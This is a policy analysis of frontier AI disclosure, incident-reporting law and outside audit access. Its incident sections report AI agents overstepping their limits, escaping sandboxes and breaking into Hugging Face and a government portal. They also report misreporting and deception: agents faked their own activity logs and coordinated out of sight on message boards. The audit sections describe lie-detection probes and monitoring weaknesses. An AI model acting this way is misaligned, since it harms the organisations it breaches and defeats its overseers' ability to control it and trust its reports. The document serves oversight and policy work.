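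| **EU Code: Safety and Security Framework** | Risk limits, assessment methods and responsibilities | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Review at least once a year |
| **EU Code: Model Report** | Case for accepting the risks, test results, safeguards, use and plans | AI Office; public summary where necessary | When the case weakens; generally every six months for the most capable models |
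| **California: frontier AI framework** | Approach to catastrophic risk, security and governance | Public | Yearly review; material changes online within 30 days |
| **California: transparency report** | Basic facts; for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | Public | With each new or substantially modified model |
| **California: internal-use summaries** | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or as agreed |

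Developers in Europe give safety information mainly to the regulator, whereas the public in California can read the framework and the transparency report. A developer can be far more specific in a confidential Model Report than on its website, but the public has to trust the AI Office to read it properly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but requires more detailed frameworks.

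### What a reader can check

Developers usually publish their safety findings in a system card, which grew out of the shorter model card and can serve as a transparency report under SB 53. Readers can verify some claims more fully than others, as with Anthropic's 2026 disclosures about Claude Mythos Preview, which Charnock and colleagues cite.

Anthropic published benchmark results for the model and reported a large jump in its cyber capabilities. It also disclosed that staff used the model widely in the later stages of development and became four times as productive on average. Before giving staff wide access, the company spent 24 hours stress-testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

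Benchmark scores are the easiest part of the documentation for outsiders to check, provided they can use the model. Anyone with an account and some money can run a released model on SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of programming tasks, and compare the result with the developer's. But Anthropic disclosed its Mythos results before release, when the public couldn't repeat the tests. Some benchmarks are also hard to run reliably even with access, including RE-Bench, which measures performance on AI research tasks, so a different score wouldn't necessarily mean the developer had cheated.

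Users of a released model can also compare its behaviour with its specification, the developer's account of how it should act. The Code requires every Model Report to include a specification that covers how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish descriptions of their models' intended behaviour. Users who keep getting a kind of answer that the specification rules out can tell that something is wrong without seeing any company records.

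Checking Anthropic's claims about internal use, by contrast, requires access to the company. Its logs would show how many people used Mythos Preview, what they used it for, and whether the 24 hours of testing came before the wider rollout. An auditor would also need the data behind the productivity figure. If the figure came from a staff survey, the auditor could recalculate the average but could not tell whether staff had judged their own productivity correctly.

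Access can also reveal flaws that a document's author didn't know about. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading a description of the system.

Even an auditor with every record has to take some claims on trust. The logs can show that the alignment test lasted 24 hours, but not that this was long enough to find a subtle problem, or that managers would have held the model back if the testers had found one. Such judgements often matter more to the release decision than any benchmark score.

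### How good the documents are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, is the broadest measure of what developers disclose. For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave companies one point for each of 100 items they disclosed adequately, covering how they build their models, what the models can do, and what happens after release.

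The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the companies covered, so it doesn't prove that the same firms became much more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training computation, and the use and effects of their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, scored in the middle. The researchers argue that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

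The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the information is true or the model is safe. IBM scored high, but it doesn't build the models that worry officials most. The new laws only partly fill these gaps. The EU requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, but they only have to give computation figures to regulators. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to include either.

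There is much less evidence on the documents that developers write under the Code and SB 53. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company should manage systemic risk. It offers developers a useful checklist and priorities, but it does not aim to grade the documents they have submitted. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly focuses on how to put SB 53 into practice. Among other topics, it covers how detailed a framework should be, which suggests that California has yet to settle what a good one looks like.

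Outside researchers can compare the published frameworks and system cards, but not full Model Reports or California's internal-use summaries, because those go to officials in confidence. Only the officials can judge the quality of these documents, and they have published no assessment of them.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Code and SB 53 both require some reporting on internal deployment, but Charnock and colleagues criticize both for not specifying what developers should disclose. They propose a list of questions in four categories. They define an internally deployed model by its use, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, so a model that is also sold to the public can count.

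| Category | One proposed disclosure | Stated benefit | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | Share of the computation for running models internally that goes to these models | Helps outsiders estimate how capable they are and how fast AI research is being automated | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| **Usage** | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | Indicates how large an internal accident could become | May reveal working methods, or attract criticism if there is little oversight |
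| **Safety mitigations** | How the company has stress-tested its safeguards | Gives assurance that they work and lets experts spot weaknesses | May show attackers, or a misaligned model, how to get around them |
| **Governance** | Which internal uses the company prohibits | Shows whether it has considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights | May expose poor internal rules and damage its reputation |

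Charnock and colleagues would handle most of the risks of disclosure by publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A standalone report suits this schedule better than a system card, which appears only with a release and could leave out months of internal research. They expect most of the cost to come from setting up the process, though they haven't estimated it.

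If companies won't answer everything, the proposal gives priority to four questions. The one about human review is probably the best, because its answer is a number that someone with access to the records could check. The question still needs its part about method, since a reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each change could approve all of them.

The proposal also acknowledges that a company that must publish what it finds may prefer not to look too closely at its own practices. Confidential reports reduce the embarrassment, but this incentive is hard to remove because the regulator will still see any unwelcome findings.

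### What a written record is worth

A developer can mislead without writing anything false, for example by describing nine tests in detail and leaving out a tenth, or by calling its safeguards "robust" without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody else can examine them. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can hold a published claim against the company if it turns out to be wrong.

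Specific claims in written documentation can be checked later. If a company writes that experts review 95% of changes to its training process, an auditor, investigator or employee can compare that with the company's records. If it writes that "appropriate human oversight" is in place, almost anything in the records will be consistent with that. The documentation's value therefore depends heavily on how specific the law requires developers to be, and SB 53 mostly leaves that to the developers.

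Set questions also make omissions harder to hide. An unanswered question on the Model Documentation Form is a visible gap, whereas a reader of a free-form report may never notice that a subject is missing. The Code's best device of this kind is probably the requirement to list in advance the conditions under which the case for accepting a model's risks would fail. If one of those conditions later occurs, the developer must update its Model Report and would struggle to argue that the change didn't matter.

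The record is useful only if somebody checks it later, and that check may come too late. If a company exaggerates its safeguards in March and an investigator finds out in November, the investigator can prove it, but the model will have been in use for eight months. Checks before release would be better, and documents can speed them up by showing testers and auditors where to look.

Documentation also can't include what nobody in the company has noticed. Virkkunen said the Commission's picture of the summer's incidents was incomplete partly because the developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

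## What do incident reports catch, and what do they miss?

Incident reports have the same limit as a developer's other documents, but with them officials don't have to wait for the next model release or quarterly summary to learn that something went wrong. Whether officials hear of a particular event depends on how the law defines an incident and when the reporting deadline starts.

### Definitions and deadlines

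California's SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
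- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior")

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same four clauses, almost word for word (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The main difference is the deadline, given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

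The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Code of Practice, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for these reports that vary with the type of harm.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
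| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| **Clock starts** | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware that its model was involved |
| **Deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days: serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days: death; 15 days: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
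| **Imminent danger to life or limb** | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| **First report** | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Same | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the response, advice to authorities |
| **Later reports** | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution, with root causes |

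The Code allows twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. This is probably because other organisations can still protect themselves against an attack that is spreading, so officials need to know about it sooner.

How a law defines the start of the reporting period can matter as much as the number of days allowed. A company in California could argue that it "discovered" an incident only when its investigation ended. In New York, the period also starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation delays the deadline less.

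### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's account. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages.

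The models found an unknown flaw in that service, gained wider permissions and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They also faked parts of their own activity logs.

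Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, but OpenAI didn't connect the breach to its own test until four days later, on 20 July.

OpenAI disclosed its role soon afterwards and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. At the end of July, European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

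California officials thought OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in to them. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold".

### Why SB 53 did not apply

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Three of the definition's four clauses clearly support this description.

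The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require a death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt. The clause on catastrophic harm relies on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct fits part of that definition, which includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but nothing reported suggests that the damage came near the law's $1 billion threshold.

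The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. It excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED nevertheless reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In an earlier test, also described by KQED, a researcher challenged a version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system. Anthropic could much more easily say that its test was designed to elicit an escape.

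On a literal reading, faking logs during a hacking test could therefore be reportable if it counted as deceiving OpenAI and the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second condition is vague enough that officials and developers could disagree about it in good faith. In the remark Mission Local quotes, Snow doesn't say which condition he thought was missing.

If the clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The public announcement fell within that time, but it wasn't a report to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law wouldn't have covered any more kinds of incident had it been in force, because its shorter deadline applies to the same four.

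The answer may differ under European law. OpenAI has signed the Code, whose five-day deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks. Herbosch considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). By October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews describes as the first test of the office's powers (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

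There are at least two reasons for doubt. First, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but it doesn't list hacking as such. Second, one of the models was unreleased, and the Act's duties generally apply to models on the EU market, although signatories to the Code are asked to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

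If the five-day deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI had until 25 July. Its early briefing of the Commission was probably in time, but a briefing may not include everything the Code requires in a report. The same distinction arose over the "RubyGems" incident. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

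### The Medicare portal

If no rule requires a company to report an incident, it can report late without breaking any rule. Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents also breached Australian government websites, reportedly including the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An agent gained access on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

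| Rule | Did a duty to report apply? | Was 10 September soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, 15 days** | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that showed higher catastrophic risk | Only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August |
| **RAISE Act, 72 hours** | No, since it takes effect in 2027; the definition matches California's | No, for any discovery date in August |
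| **EU Code, 5 days** | Possibly, if the breach was serious and EU rules reach an incident in Australia | No, for any discovery date in August |
| **EU Code, 15 days** | Only if there was serious harm, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | Only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August |

The right-hand column treats the notice to Australia as if it had gone to the correct office, but it hadn't. Ordinary reports go to California under SB 53, to New York under the RAISE Act and to European authorities under the Code. OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to tell the government whose system its agent had entered, possibly without breaking any of these rules.

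The delay before discovery was even longer. OpenAI found out at least 44 days after the agent gained access, and no deadline covers that period because every deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident. The Code helps somewhat by asking signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. But the surest way to shorten the delay is for developers to monitor their agents properly while they are running.

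### How wide should the definition be?

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to report more. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* also reported that lawmakers had weakened the duty to report hacking. These changes are hard to reconcile with the Act's findings, which say that reporting should help the government respond when new capabilities "may pose a threat to the public". If developers must report a loss of control only after the model has injured someone, officials will get little warning.

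Most of the events that a narrow definition leaves out are near misses, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it reported publicly that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company paused the model. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about the escape, although the next one might do real damage.

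At Tarn, a fictional company, the model Larch used a password it had found to reach a server outside its test environment. Nobody was hurt, and Larch didn't deceive anyone, so Tarn wouldn't have to report it in California or New York. In Europe the event would probably count as a near miss, and the Code asks for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents that may be connected to them.

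A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern about over-reporting is reasonable. Suppose Tarn runs 200,000 agent sessions a day, and an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 10,000. If each case were reportable, Tarn would send 20 reports a day, or 7,300 a year. Five such companies would send 36,500 a year, and officials would need about ten full-time staff to read them at half an hour each.

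A state could afford ten people to read the reports. The greater danger is that they would get used to trivial reports and skim the one that mattered. Developers might also write each report less carefully if they had to write 20 a day.

The US has had similar trouble defining which ordinary cyberattacks companies must report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies 72 hours to report certain incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but Congress left the agency to define them. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 covered "substantial" incidents, such as a substantial loss of confidentiality or a serious impact on the safety of operational systems. It would have applied to more than 300,000 organisations, and many companies objected that it was too broad. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, leaving the definition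 unsettled more than three years after the law passed.

Frontier AI has far fewer companies to regulate, which makes a broad definition more manageable. But terms like "substantial" and the Code's "serious cybersecurity breach" cause the same difficulty at any scale, because the company has to judge whether its own incident was bad enough to report.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report when an event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such an event could be a model acting autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's wording makes his claim plausible.

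### Proposals to add loss of control

Proposals made in 2026 would add loss-of-control events to California's definition of a reportable incident, even when nobody is injured. OpenAI, whose leadership had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked the state in August to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Carnegie Endowment says in its November report, *Trust but Verify*, that California will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

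The simplest amendment would delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from SB 53's clause on loss of control. The clause would then probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so the amended clause could also cover minor errors that few people would want reported to the state, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

A better test might be whether the agent entered another organisation's system without permission, or kept running after staff tried to stop it. Developers could usually tell from their records, without estimating how close the event had come to a catastrophe. They could report lesser escapes in the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers already send to California every three months. Officials would then see whether the number of escapes was rising without reading a report on each one.

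Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act provides for an annual review by the Department of Technology, starting by January 2027, but the review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Changing what counts as an incident would take a new bill. New York's annual report, by contrast, can include recommended changes to any part of the state's law.

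### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders found some of the summer's incidents before the developer reported them. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Four outside researchers investigated DseWiki, a collaborative German site for developers, and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) summarises their findings. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used the site to store results, exchange answers and leave clues for later agents. The researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents.

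The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the case but wouldn't say when. The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported the case promptly or only after the researchers had found it.

California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the Code requires signatories to tell users and other companies about any direct reporting channels. This helps when the victim knows an AI model was responsible. Hugging Face could see an automated agent had attacked it, but OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. An outsider would also struggle to show that an event met SB 53's definition, since evidence that a model deceived its developer will usually be in the developer's logs.

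Outside researchers can contribute more by reporting flaws, which are weaknesses in a model that may not have harmed anyone yet. FLARE-AI (June 2026) addresses this kind of reporting. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already proposed a standard form for flaw reports and a system for sending them to every developer that might be affected. The system is particularly useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Under incident rules, by contrast, each report goes from one developer to one office.

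Flaw reports can arrive before any harm is done, and they don't depend on the developer noticing or admitting the problem. But they need to be sorted carefully, because a minor flaw may otherwise prompt a drastic response, as arguably happened with Fable 5. Researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw if finding it required breaking a company's terms of use, so some proposals would give them legal protection.

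### What California does with a report

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through an online portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It must review what developers submit and may review reports from the public. It can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The law's section on incident reports doesn't require the office to investigate an incident, reply to the developer or warn companies that might face the same danger.

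The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. Even the versions sent to legislators may leave out material that companies consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York will follow a year later. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, details of an incident could identify the company, so the annual report may be very general.

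In August 2026, the office's page on the Act showed no incident reports or statistics. Developers may have reported nothing, or they may have reported incidents the office wasn't yet required to discuss. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual report may not settle this, because it covers only critical safety incidents. If officials still hold that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't one, they can leave it out.

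## How much access does an outside auditor need?

How much access an outside auditor needs depends on what it wants to check. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making, but checking whether staff shut down a runaway agent within five hours requires access inside the company. The same is true when a developer decides that an incident wasn't reportable. Officials who see only the developer's reports can't tell whether that decision was right, but an auditor can find out if the developer opens the relevant logs, files and offices.

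### What each kind of access can settle

Researchers usually describe access by how far into the model an auditor can see. With black-box access the auditor sees only outputs, and with white-box access also the model's internal computations or its weights. "Grey-box" covers the steps in between. These terms leave out the company's records and staff, which matter at least as much when the claim is about the company's conduct. Suppose an auditor arrives at Tarn, the fictional developer of a model called Larch:

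| Access to | What the auditor gets | A claim by Tarn that it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | Larch's answers to the auditor's own prompts | "Larch refuses to write attack code" |
| **Output probabilities** | How likely Larch was to produce each possible next word | "Larch would hardly ever give this dangerous answer" |
| **Internal activations** | The numbers Larch computes on the way to an answer | "Larch answers honestly" |
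| **Weights** | The model itself, to run, alter and retrain | "Further training can't easily remove Larch's safeguards" |
| **Training data** | The material Larch learned from | "We took out instructions for making nerve agents" |
| **Logs** | Records of what Larch and its users did | "Staff stopped the escaped copy within five hours" |
| **Documents** | Test plans, internal reports and minutes | "Managers saw the cyber results before they approved the release" |
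| **Staff** | Interviews and demonstrations | "Nobody refused a request to repeat the tests" |

Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of runs an auditor needs. If Larch gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only text needs about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely that answer is in a single pass by multiplying together the chance of each word in it. The result applies only to that exact wording, though, and there may be thousands of other ways to say the same thing.

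Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the full text from users. This raw chain of thought is technically an output, but auditors value it because it can contain a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer. Finding a problem there is stronger evidence than finding none, because the written reasoning may leave out whatever determined the answer.

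Access to the model can't replace access to the company, or the reverse. An auditor can't learn from Larch's weights that a manager refused to repeat the cyber tests, or from Tarn's minutes how Larch behaves under attack. Some questions require both kinds of access. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for analysing whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. To answer that for Tarn, an auditor would need access to Larch to test its capabilities, to the monitoring system to find its gaps, and to logs to check whether anything had already gone undetected.

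### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should state how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for third-party audits of leading developers, sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At higher levels, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on its word.

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
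|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
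| **AAL-3** | Still fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Ruling out deception is very difficult, because Tarn's auditor would have to know that no unlisted copy of Larch was running anywhere and that nobody had edited the logs before handing them over.

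The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters more for now. An auditor who examines one model may pass it and miss a danger elsewhere in the company, such as an unreleased model that staff run with few controls. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this mistake "abstraction error" and recommends that auditors look at computing hardware and governance as well as software. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they stop being true. That could happen within days if the developer keeps adjusting the model.

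The levels are sensible, but they don't measure how much each extra kind of access improves an audit. A company negotiating with an auditor would want to know this, because every extra kind has drawbacks.

### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how far into the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random settings. If a probe with little access and many queries scores as well as one with deep access and few queries, a company that won't open its model could offer the auditor more queries instead.

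This works well for fairness audits, which measure how differently a model treats two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each gave a yes-or-no answer based on five inputs, and had the probe estimate the gap from between 4 and 100 queries. For the larger probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3.

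The result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs. Suppose the lender's auditor compares approval rates among 100 applicants, 50 from each group. The standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.45 × 0.55/50) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points, so a true gap of 15 points could easily be measured as 5 or 25 points. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error falls to 1 point. A regulator could therefore get good fairness audits from outside researchers without making the company reveal anything about how its model works inside, as long as the researchers could send enough queries.

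### Catching a developer that swaps its answers

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every response a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

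One task was to detect manipulation, in which a developer secretly answers a different question from the one the auditor asked. For example, when the auditor asks how a hiring model rates one applicant, the developer might return the rating of a similar applicant whom the model treated better. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and prepared an honest and a swapped response to each query. To make the swapped response plausible, they took it from the closest input that had received the opposite answer with similar confidence.

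When the probe had only yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a plausible "no" looks the same whether it belongs to this applicant or another. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Adding these gains to 0.50 gives an average of about 0.69, which is better than guessing but too low to justify accusing a company of fraud.

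More queries helped only up to about 100 per model, and mostly when the probe had access to more than the model's prediction. An auditor with the weights could detect this kind of cheating without a probe, by running the model on the right input and comparing the answers.

### Catching a model that lies

The lie-detection task used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from the Liars' Bench dataset. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

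| What the probe had | AUROC | Approximate error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.73 | 33% |
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 18% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 16% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 7% |
| Maximum data and full access, same type of lie | 0.99 | 5% |
| Maximum data and full access, new types of lie | 0.67 | 38% |

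The 0.73 follows from Goyal and colleagues' finding that the extra transcripts added about 0.17 when the probe had no internal access. The error rates are rough conversions of the scores, based on the assumptions that suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and that the auditor sets the threshold so that the probe misses lies as often as it flags honest replies.

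Access to one internal layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts (0.92 versus 0.90). An auditor without internal access could therefore nearly make up for this with more transcripts, and on Mistral could do so completely. Access to more layers had sharply diminishing returns. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

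The benefit of full access varied considerably between models. With only the reply text, the score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, and full access added 0.21 on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma. A rule that guaranteed just enough access to audit Gemma would therefore give auditors of Mistral far less access than they need.

Even a probe that scores 0.98 would be awkward to use. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and an auditor screens a million replies with a probe that misclassifies 7% of lies and 7% of honest replies. The probe would catch about 930 of the 1,000 lies, but it would also flag about 70,000 honest replies, so only around one flag in 75 would be right. The auditor could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but the probe would then miss more lies.

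The drop to 0.67 on new types of lie is much more worrying. In one type, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful intent. In another, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. Probes did worst when a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Adding transcripts often made scores on new types of lie slightly worse, and adding access did the same for some types. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

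An auditor of a frontier model would have this problem. There are few confirmed examples of such a model deceiving its developer, and the easiest way to produce more is to tell the model to lie. A detector trained on those examples could do well in testing but miss the deception the auditor was hired to find.

The paper's scores shouldn't be applied directly to frontier audits. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny, and the language models were far smaller than the systems that worry regulators. A better probe might achieve more with the same resources, so a low score doesn't prove that the access was useless. But the contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes every combination look better than an auditor with one attempt could expect. The general finding that the right access depends on the question is probably more reliable than any of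 the scores.

### Finding a hidden objective

Access in these experiments stopped at internal activations, so they can't show what an auditor gains from weights or training data. A 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues gives some evidence. They gave a model a hidden objective and challenged other teams to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model through an interface did not.

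The game is closer to a real audit than lie detection with labelled examples is, because the teams had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the model. Access to training data could plausibly help a lot with that. If a developer has rewarded a model for some odd behaviour, the data may contain evidence of it, whereas a team with only interface access has to think of a question that brings the behaviour out.

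Still, this was a single game, and one team's failure doesn't prove that interface access can never be enough. The successful team had both weights and data, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. Knowing this would be useful because a company might let auditors search its training data on site but not hand over its weights.

### What auditors have been given

Most outside evaluators still work through an interface. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its agent software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. This is generous black-box access, similar to what METR had earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, according to its *Frontier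 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

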